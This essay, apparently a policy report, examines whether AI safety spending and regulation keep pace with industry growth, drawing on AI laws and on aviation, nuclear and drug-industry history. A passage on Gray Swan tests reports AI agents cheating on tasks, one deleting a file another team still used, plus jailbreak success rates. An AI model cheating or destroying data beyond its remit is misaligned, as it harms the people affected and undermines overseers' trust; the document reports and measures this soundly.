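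Their figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader would match the leader's present model in a little under two years.

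The real gaps in spending are larger than that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers over slightly different periods in 2024 and 2025:

| Developer | Research computing ($ million) | Share spent on final training runs | Final training runs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
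| Z.ai | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |
| MiniMax | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as the other two on final training runs, the ones that produce the released models. At 3.6-fold a year, that gap would take a little over two years to close. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes open-weight models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, as "not too far behind in quality". Epoch AI doesn't give the lag in months, but this description suggests it is shorter than two years. Language models may have become cheaper faster than image classifiers did, and followers also have other ways to catch up.

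One way followers can spend less is to skip the experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, such as trying out ideas. A follower who learns from papers or rumours which ideas worked doesn't have to pay for the failures. If followers did this, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's, which is true of MiniMax but hardly of Z.ai.

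Capability also spreads through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose.

Leading developers can also give a model away by releasing its weights. Other developers then get the capability without paying for the training, and the original developer can't take the model back or enforce rules on its use. Pilz and colleagues also mention theft and staff who change employers as ways that capability spreads. Publication is now a less important route than it was. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but published almost nothing about GPT-4's.

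### How many models there will be

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass fixed levels of training computation. Some laws use such levels to decide which developers have extra duties. In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 was the first to pass, and two had used more than 10^26. For the end of 2026, they expected 51 to 119 models above 10^25 operations (median 77) and 12 to 38 above 10^26 (median 24).

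The database behind the forecast runs some months behind new releases, so a reliable count for 2026 won't be available until 2027. The forecast's main assumption has held up so far. Kumar and Manning assumed that the computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. Their main source projected that the world's supply of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold and the share in use 1.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the supply tripled in 2025. If the share in use grew as projected, the computing used for AI grew 4.5-fold.

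The forecast may be less accurate about who trains the models. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train models at the largest scale, but Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has agreed to rent one of its largest data centres to Anthropic.

A rising count of models is less worrying if only those near the frontier are dangerous. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far is steady, at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But the ability to help design a pathogen is just as dangerous three years after a model first has it, and the number of models with any fixed ability keeps rising. If methods keep improving at the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, 4 × 10^24 operations will achieve next year what takes 10^25 today,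 so counts based on computation understate this rise.

### How much developers differ

The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute show a wide range of safety practices. They are averages of the marks its reviewers gave, on a scale where an A is worth 4:

| Developer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
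| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in the previous round, four did worse this time and only Meta improved. Three of the four (Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) were already near the bottom, and the fourth was OpenAI.

The grades partly measure openness. The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey have the four lowest scores, and a developer that does good safety work without publishing it would score poorly. I doubt differences in openness explain most of the gap, since Mistral and DeepSeek had not even published a safety framework.

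Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. The security company Gray Swan runs the same safety tests on models from many developers and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

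OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of some of the worst models. But two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated more often than the open-weight models.

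The last result is surprising, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released within three months of Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a cheap model that beats larger ones on several benchmarks, and it was Google's third Flash release in six weeks (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*). Perhaps Google had too little time to fix the problem, or perhaps it learned how only later. Anthropic's rate also fell between models, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Either way, a company's safety budget is weak evidence about the safety of any one of its products.

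A small budget doesn't explain all the bad results. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, so it could have afforded a serious safety team. Z.ai and MiniMax are poor by comparison. If Z.ai had spent a fifth of its research computing budget on safety, it would have spent $43 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's spending on research computing.

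The cheating rates have wide error margins, and the ranking changes on other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

The weakest safeguards matter most for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the model. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, people broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time against Terra and 70% of the time against Nemotron. An attacker who chooses a model with weaker safeguards may have to accept a less capable one.

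### Why the leaders' safety work may still protect everyone

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to run into most dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. This has happened in computer security. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for under $50 a run, before any follower is known to have had a model that could do the same. Google lets only members of a special access programme use a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that finds and repairs such flaws. In December 2026 the British institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, successfully attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness, so defenders know what cheaper models may soon be able to do.

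A patched software flaw stays fixed no matter whose model attacks it. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a slightly weaker model helped design. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on models of GPT-5's generation, found that four of them beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and that most had inadequate biological safeguards. A leading developer's head start helps much less against biological threats unless people use it to prepare in other ways, such as watching for outbreaks. The head start doesn't help at all if the developer fails to notice what its model can do.

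Safety methods spread too, often for free. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, published guidance on cyber risks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Two days later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its own assessment of the risks from advanced models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). So the idea of testing for extreme risks has reached China, though DeepSeek's grade suggests that companies don't always adopt a method just because it is free.

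A developer that trains its model on Claude's answers could accidentally copy Claude's refusals and some of its honesty. But the developer chooses which answers to collect, and if it mainly wants a model that programs better, it will collect code. It may also copy an older model that behaves worse.

### What each developer has to do for itself

Developers can reuse one another's research findings, training methods and software patches at almost no cost, so total spending is a fair measure of this kind of safety work. Other safety work has to be repeated for each model: testing it for dangerous capabilities, training it to behave, building and updating its filters, monitoring how people use it and protecting its weights from theft.

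Outsiders can do some of a developer's safety work. Gray Swan, for example, tests new models and had published reports on 78 of them by December 2026. But only the developer can delay a release or retrain a model that does badly in tests.

Safety work that every developer must repeat takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. If a proper set of tests cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.2% of OpenAI's research computing budget in the table and 7% of MiniMax's. Open-weight developers also can't monitor the copies of their models that other people run. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but those people can retrain it to stop refusing.

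The amount of safety work that has to be repeated for each model also grows with the number of models. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be 12 times as many models trained with more than 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 as in April 2025. Sharing tests and tools can reduce the cost per model, but that cost would have to fall to one-twelfth for the same total budget to cover them all.

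## Laws that make safety spending rise with model scale

A law can make a developer spend on safety whether or not its managers or customers care, so laws might reach developers that other sources of automatic growth miss. How fast the spending grows depends on what the law ties it to. Most AI safety laws so far impose duties on companies that cross a threshold, such as one for computing power or revenue. Legislators could instead make developers spend a set proportion of their budgets on safety, or charge them fees to pay for a regulator.

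### Why a threshold produces a step

Suppose one law makes every company that spends at least $1 billion a year on AI development do safety work costing $20 million a year. Another makes every company spend 2% of its development budget on safety. The figures are invented, but they show how differently the two laws work as a company grows:

| Yearly development spending | Required by the threshold law | Share of spending | Required by the 2% law |
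|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0 | 0% | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% | $800 million |

The threshold law produces all its safety spending in one step, at $1 billion. Above that, the elasticity of safety spending is zero, while under the 2% law it is always 1. A fee that covers a regulator's costs grows only if those costs do. If ten companies split the costs of a $20 million office equally, each pays $2 million, however much it spends on AI.

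A threshold law raises safety spending across an industry more effectively when growth comes from new companies. If ten companies are already above the threshold, required spending doubles when ten more cross it but stays the same when the original ten double in size. Required spending therefore would not rise in response to the growing concentration of computing power at Anthropic and OpenAI that Epoch AI expects.

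Legislators can soften this by adding more thresholds, or by attaching duties to each new model. They can also word a duty so that it takes more work as models become more dangerous. For example, a duty to keep the risk of catastrophe low could become much more expensive to meet, while running ten particular tests costs about the same every year.

### The laws in Europe and three American states

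Two major laws with duties for the most capable models are in force at the end of 2026, and two more start to apply in January 2027:

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
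| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a charge to fund the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |

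The EU law comes closest to a rule about safety resources through its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code doesn't specify amounts, so its effect depends on how strictly the European Commission's AI Office interprets "appropriate".

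The American laws mainly require disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it decides whether to release a model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a quarterly summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

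Illinois went further, becoming the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer pays for the audit, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Once the audits begin in 2028, a new company gets only 90 days from the time it qualifies as a large developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

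New York and Illinois also charge each large developer a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such charge. As with user fees in some other industries, the charge means the regulator does not have to compete with schools and roads for tax money. However, the total collected depends on how large an office the state decides to run, so an AI boom would not automatically increase it.

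### What compliance costs a frontier developer

None of these laws seems to have come with an official estimate of what a frontier developer will pay to comply. The European Commission published its impact assessment in 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models.

Even a high guess at compliance costs is small compared with a frontier developer's budget. A cost of $20 million a year would equal 4% of OpenAI's spending on final training runs and 0.4% of its spending on all research computing, based on Epoch AI's 2024 figures. Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about four and a half hours at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

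The American fines are small too. A $1 million fine would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's computing. The original version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the state cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A capped fine matters less to a company as it grows, whereas the European maximum rises with revenue and would be $1.5 billion for a developer that takes in $50 billion.

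Supporters of these laws want the cost to be low partly because that makes it hard to argue that the laws will drive developers away. A company may also fear a public finding that it lied about catastrophic risk much more than it fears the fine.

### Requiring a share of the budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, contains the best-known proposal for a proportional rule. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion, before counting staff costs. Olson found that 3.4% of staff across four companies worked on safety. If safety got the same share of Anthropic's research computing, it got about $140 million,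 and the proposal would mean roughly a tenfold increase.

Such a rule would, at least on paper, keep the safety share from falling as companies grow. But the share depends heavily on what counts as safety. A one-third rule would give every company a strong reason to choose the broadest definition, and "ethical use" could cover many kinds of work. Threshold laws give companies much less reason to relabel other spending as safety, because no duty under them depends on the size of the safety budget.

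A defender of the rule could accept a lot of relabelling. If half of the required third were relabelled product work, the other half would still be about 17% of the budget, five times 3.4%. A harder problem is that the company might not find enough good researchers to hire, and would spend the money on computing power instead.

None of the three state laws sets a share of spending for safety, and neither does the main federal bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would make a proportional rule easier to write later, because it defines "AI-related development expenditures" as everything a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. That is close to the denominator such a rule would need. The bill uses the definition only to decide which companies are large, and it doesn't require them to report how much of the money goes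 to safety.

### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act sets two spending thresholds for its heavier duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI development spending and more than $50 million of revenue over the previous three years, must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with $10 billion of spending and over $5 billion of revenue in the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the company is doing enough about catastrophic risk. The verifier must report at least every six months.

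This second level is the most serious attempt in any of these texts to make safety work rise with capability. An applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in AI, and the government must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law, because practices can change without a new act of Congress.

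But the verifiers would accept mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected loss from catastrophe of $40 billion would pass. A later model with benefits of $500 billion and an expected loss of $400 billion would pass too, though the expected loss is ten times as large. If models become useful faster than they become dangerous, the required safety work might hardly rise.

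The fees need only cover the cost of registering large developers, so Congress would have to find other money for licensing verifiers and reading incident reports.

The bill would override the state laws on frontier safety, including those of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving in place general laws and laws that protect children. Most of the rival proposals would do the same:

- A draft that the bill's sponsors released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
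- OpenAI's June blueprint would have Congress adopt the main features of the state laws and then stop states from making their own. A government body would test each model before release but couldn't block it.
- Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, along with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
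- Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would override the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act. It would also let evaluators certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

None of these had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only that the House received the bill on 23 July and sent it to two committees. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described Congress as weighing a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the technology industry still wanted a single national rulebook.

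Replacing state law with federal law wouldn't necessarily reduce safety spending, since the FRONTIER Act requires more than any state law does. Timing is a bigger concern. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warned that under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress could override state laws years before the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them exist. The FRONTIER Act could also leave a gap. If it passed on 1 January 2027 and the government licensed the first verifier at the end of that year, the largest developers might not need one until the end of 2028. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would by then be 16 times as high as when the Act passed.

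Hashim points out that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could raise the requirements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, a legal duty to buy audits could produce a growing number of audits but very little extra safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

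### Examiners whom companies invite in

Two developers have given outside examiners access without waiting for Congress to act. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

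OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements add expert scrutiny now, more than a year before the Illinois audits begin. They also show that a company can copy a rival's safety practice within weeks, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" predicts. But they don't require the number of examiners to grow with the company. If Anthropic doubles in size, METR's team there stays at six unless both sides agree to enlarge it. METR would also need more money from donors to do so, because it takes none from AI companies.

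A law could make invitations like these mandatory, but it couldn't create the examiners. State representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, told Rewind 93.5 that there are enough small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the audits. Khan thinks the private assessors in OpenAI's plan would have to start from scratch. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

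They may both be right, because the tasks differ. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but judging whether those procedures would contain a deceptive model takes experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

### Paperwork

A company can meet many of the American duties with lawyers and report writers. The company writes its own framework, and it is penalized mainly for missing documents, false statements and failing to follow that framework. Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint a developer would also decide what to leave out of its public reports, and the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own rules.

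A developer can also spend less on compliance by promising less. Under the New York law, it may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published detailed reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so a similar change would probably be lawful.

The leading companies were already doing much of this work. New York's legislators acknowledged in the act that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. For those companies, the law's main effect may be to keep them from abandoning the work under pressure. Companies without a framework will have to do more new work.

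Defenders of these laws can reply that paperwork makes later rules possible, because regulators can't require better tests until they know which tests companies run. New York's new office can make further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a company could weaken its own framework. These are good answers, but they depend on officials using their powers, so the resulting growth in safety work wouldn't be automatic.

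### Thresholds that age

A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. If methods improve as fast as they once did for image recognition, in about two and a half years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models using 10^25 operations. The American laws wouldn't apply to that model, even though it would be as dangerous as one they cover today.

The FRONTIER Act requires the government to review the thresholds every two years and account for better methods and chips, but allows it only to raise them. That would help if the law covered too many harmless models, but if dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop, only Congress could lower the thresholds. The EU law is more flexible, since the Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it.

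Revenue tests also let a company with billions from investors but no product to sell avoid the heavier duties in all three states, and would do the same under the FRONTIER Act. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, says that basing coverage on research spending lets smaller innovators build technology without needless red tape. This is reasonable for most start-ups, but some developers that worry safety researchers are also small. At the rates Epoch AI found for 2024 and 2025, three years of research computing would cost Z.ai about $650 million and MiniMax about $420 million. Neither would count as large unless other costs or later growth took it past $1 billion.

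### Developers abroad

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, including those that foreign companies sell there. Its revenue test counts affiliates, so a developer that belongs to a large group like Alibaba could easily meet it. Releasing an open-weight model may count as deploying it in New York. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States, and withdrawing the model wouldn't remove the copies people had already made.

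Governments have more power over companies that want to sell to businesses, because they can control access to those customers. A foreign developer that hopes to earn billions in Europe or America has a reason to comply, which gets stronger as the market grows. A developer that gives its models away, or sells only at home, has little to lose by ignoring foreign rules. China has promised to set its own safety standards, which could reach developers that American states can't.

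## What happened to safety spending in aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals

AI laws are too new to show whether legal duties make safety effort grow with an industry. Aviation, nuclear power and drug-making have had such duties for decades, and all three do far more safety work than they did in their early years. None has a clear safety budget, so nobody can calculate an elasticity directly. The available evidence is the risk of dying on a flight, the cost of building a reactor, the size of drug trials and the budget of the drug regulator.

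### Aviation

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and, according to MIT News, roughly 4 billion a year by the end of the 2010s. Airlines, aircraft makers, airports and governments each pay for part of the safety work.

Some of that work benefits the whole industry. Under international rules dating from 1951, governments investigate crashes to prevent new ones, not to assign blame, and they normally publish their findings. When an investigation reveals a fault, every airline that flies the same aircraft can fix it, including competitors of the airline involved. American pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme NASA has run since 1976, so the industry also learns from errors that hurt nobody.

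Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) measured the results as deaths per passenger boarding. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their figures for the whole world. The last column below shows how many people would die each year if 4 billion passengers faced that risk:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths a year at 4 billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 11,400 |
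| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 5,300 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3,100 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1,500 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 510 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 290 |

Passenger numbers rose about 13-fold while the risk of death per passenger fell about 39-fold, so the expected number of deaths fell by about two-thirds. Aviation safety therefore improved faster than the industry grew, though these figures don't measure spending on safety. The data end in 2022, so they exclude the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people and led Fortune (2025) to revisit the data.

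Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and rigorous work by government agencies, but the study didn't measure how much each contributed. One of Barnett's examples, the collision-avoidance system, took decades to reach most aircraft. Engineers began working on such devices after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Congress didn't require them until 1987, a year after a collision over a suburb of Los Angeles, and large airliners had until the end of 1993 to comply.

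In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group, although many airlines in both groups fly the same models of aircraft. The least safe countries have been improving only about as fast as the safest, so they aren't catching up.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case in which oversight failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work, so the amount of checking can grow with the company at little public cost. But the FAA still needs enough experts to oversee these employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

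Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

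Customer demand made the problem worse. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required that training, so it had a financial reason to play down how much the new software changed the aircraft.

The crashes also show that a country's good safety record can leave out its own failures. The two airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, so the deaths count against the least safe group of countries in Barnett and Reig Torra's data, even though Americans designed and certified the aircraft.

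### Nuclear power

American nuclear capacity grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, but then utilities almost stopped ordering reactors. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, counted only two projects that had begun construction since the 1990s. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of the other, the expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, rose from an initial $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. The expansion's second reactor began commercial operation in 2024.

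Safety requirements kept rising throughout this period, and so did construction costs. Using data on 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that the cost per unit of capacity rose by 115% each time the country's cumulative capacity doubled. If c is the cost per unit and x is cumulative capacity, this means

c = k × x^1.1

where k is a constant. After three doublings, a unit of capacity would cost about ten times as much. Most technologies get cheaper with experience. But American reactors became more expensive even when utilities repeated a design, and for three of the four most common designs the first plant was the cheapest.

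It is unclear how much of the extra money paid for safety. From 1976 to 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and site supervision. A 1988 government cost database listed several possible reasons, including design changes during construction, low worker morale and a rapid increase in safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also begun stationing inspectors at the plants, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic.

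Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Safety probably contributed more than that, because another 30% or so of the rise came from research and development that partly served safety goals. For example, a new design could cool itself with less help from its operators, but needed a steel shell five times as thick.

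The containment building makes up only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so these percentages may not apply to the rest. Much of the money also did nothing to improve safety. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials. An AI company's safety budget could likewise grow for years without making its models much safer.

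Researchers disagree about whether nuclear costs had to rise. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected cost histories for 349 reactors in seven countries. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France and covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide. Nordhaus argued in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the pro-nuclear think tank Breakthrough Institute, that the dramatic cost increase was an American problem. About a third of the American fleet was under construction when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the cost of those reactors then soared.

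*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) accused the study of picking convenient data and overlooking problems with the French figures. It also objected to the inclusion of early experimental and demonstration reactors, which can distort the trend, and to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly during construction, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a five-year project and 68% to that of a twelve-year project. Overnight costs therefore miss much of the harm from delays, including delays that safety rules cause.

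The accident can't be the whole explanation, because costs had started rising before it. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in the seven countries went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s, as construction of new reactors stalled.

The Three Mile Island accident changed how American nuclear plants operated. Within nine months, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from across the industry to inspect and grade each plant. The utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. INPO was voluntary, but the utilities had a strong reason to support it because another accident anywhere in the country could have led the government to close all their plants.

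A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year in the early 1990s. These shutdowns can be early signs of trouble, and they are a better guide to safety in one country than deaths per unit of electricity, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for deaths to show a useful trend. INPO, the NRC's new rules and the operators' growing experience all probably contributed to the decline.

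Since 1991, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to recover most of its budget from the companies it licenses. If a few plants close and the NRC's costs stay the same, the remaining plants pay more.

Nuclear power is a poor example of industry growth increasing safety effort, because safety work became a larger part of the business while construction was stopping, and its cost may have helped to stop it. American utilities could also accept expensive rules more easily than AI companies can, because most were regional monopolies that could pass much of the cost on to customers without losing them to a less careful rival.

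### Pharmaceuticals

The drug industry grew from a trade in patent medicines to one with more than 24,000 approved prescription products on the American market, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates them. The agency's drug laboratory began in 1902 with one chemist. In 2025, the review of prescription drugs took the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

At first, customers had little protection and couldn't protect themselves. The 1906 law didn't require companies to test their products, and the government had to prove that a label was false before it could remove a drug from the market. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the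 jury sided with him.

A senator introduced a stricter drug bill in 1933. Congress still hadn't passed it in 1937, when a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Ballentine (1981), in *Sulfanilamide Disaster*, notes that lawmakers had settled most of their disagreements by then, so the deaths hastened a law that was nearly ready. From 1938, companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

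The next big change followed the thalidomide disaster, which happened mostly outside the United States. Thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with malformations after their mothers took the drug, a sleeping pill. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, and news reports about her work created support for a stronger law. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence that many drugs worked. The law Congress passed in October 1962 therefore went well beyond the danger thalidomide had exposed, requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. According to an FDA history, the agency later had to arrange a review of about 4,000 drugs that it had approved on safety alone.

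Testing kept growing after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the average application for a new drug grew from 38,000 pages in 1977–1980 to 91,000 in 1989–1992. *Price Indexes for Clinical Trial Research* (Berndt and Cockburn, 2013) found that payments to researchers per trial patient rose 4.5-fold between 1989 and 2011, while the cost of staff, equipment and other inputs rose only 2.2-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from trials that demanded more work at each site.

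But larger trials didn't always mean more evidence for each drug. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) compared the main trials for drugs approved in 1995–1997 and 2015–2017. The median trial grew from 277 to 467 patients and from 11 to 24 weeks, but the share of approvals based on at least two such trials fell from 81% to 53%. The total number of patients in the main trials for a typical approval didn't change significantly.

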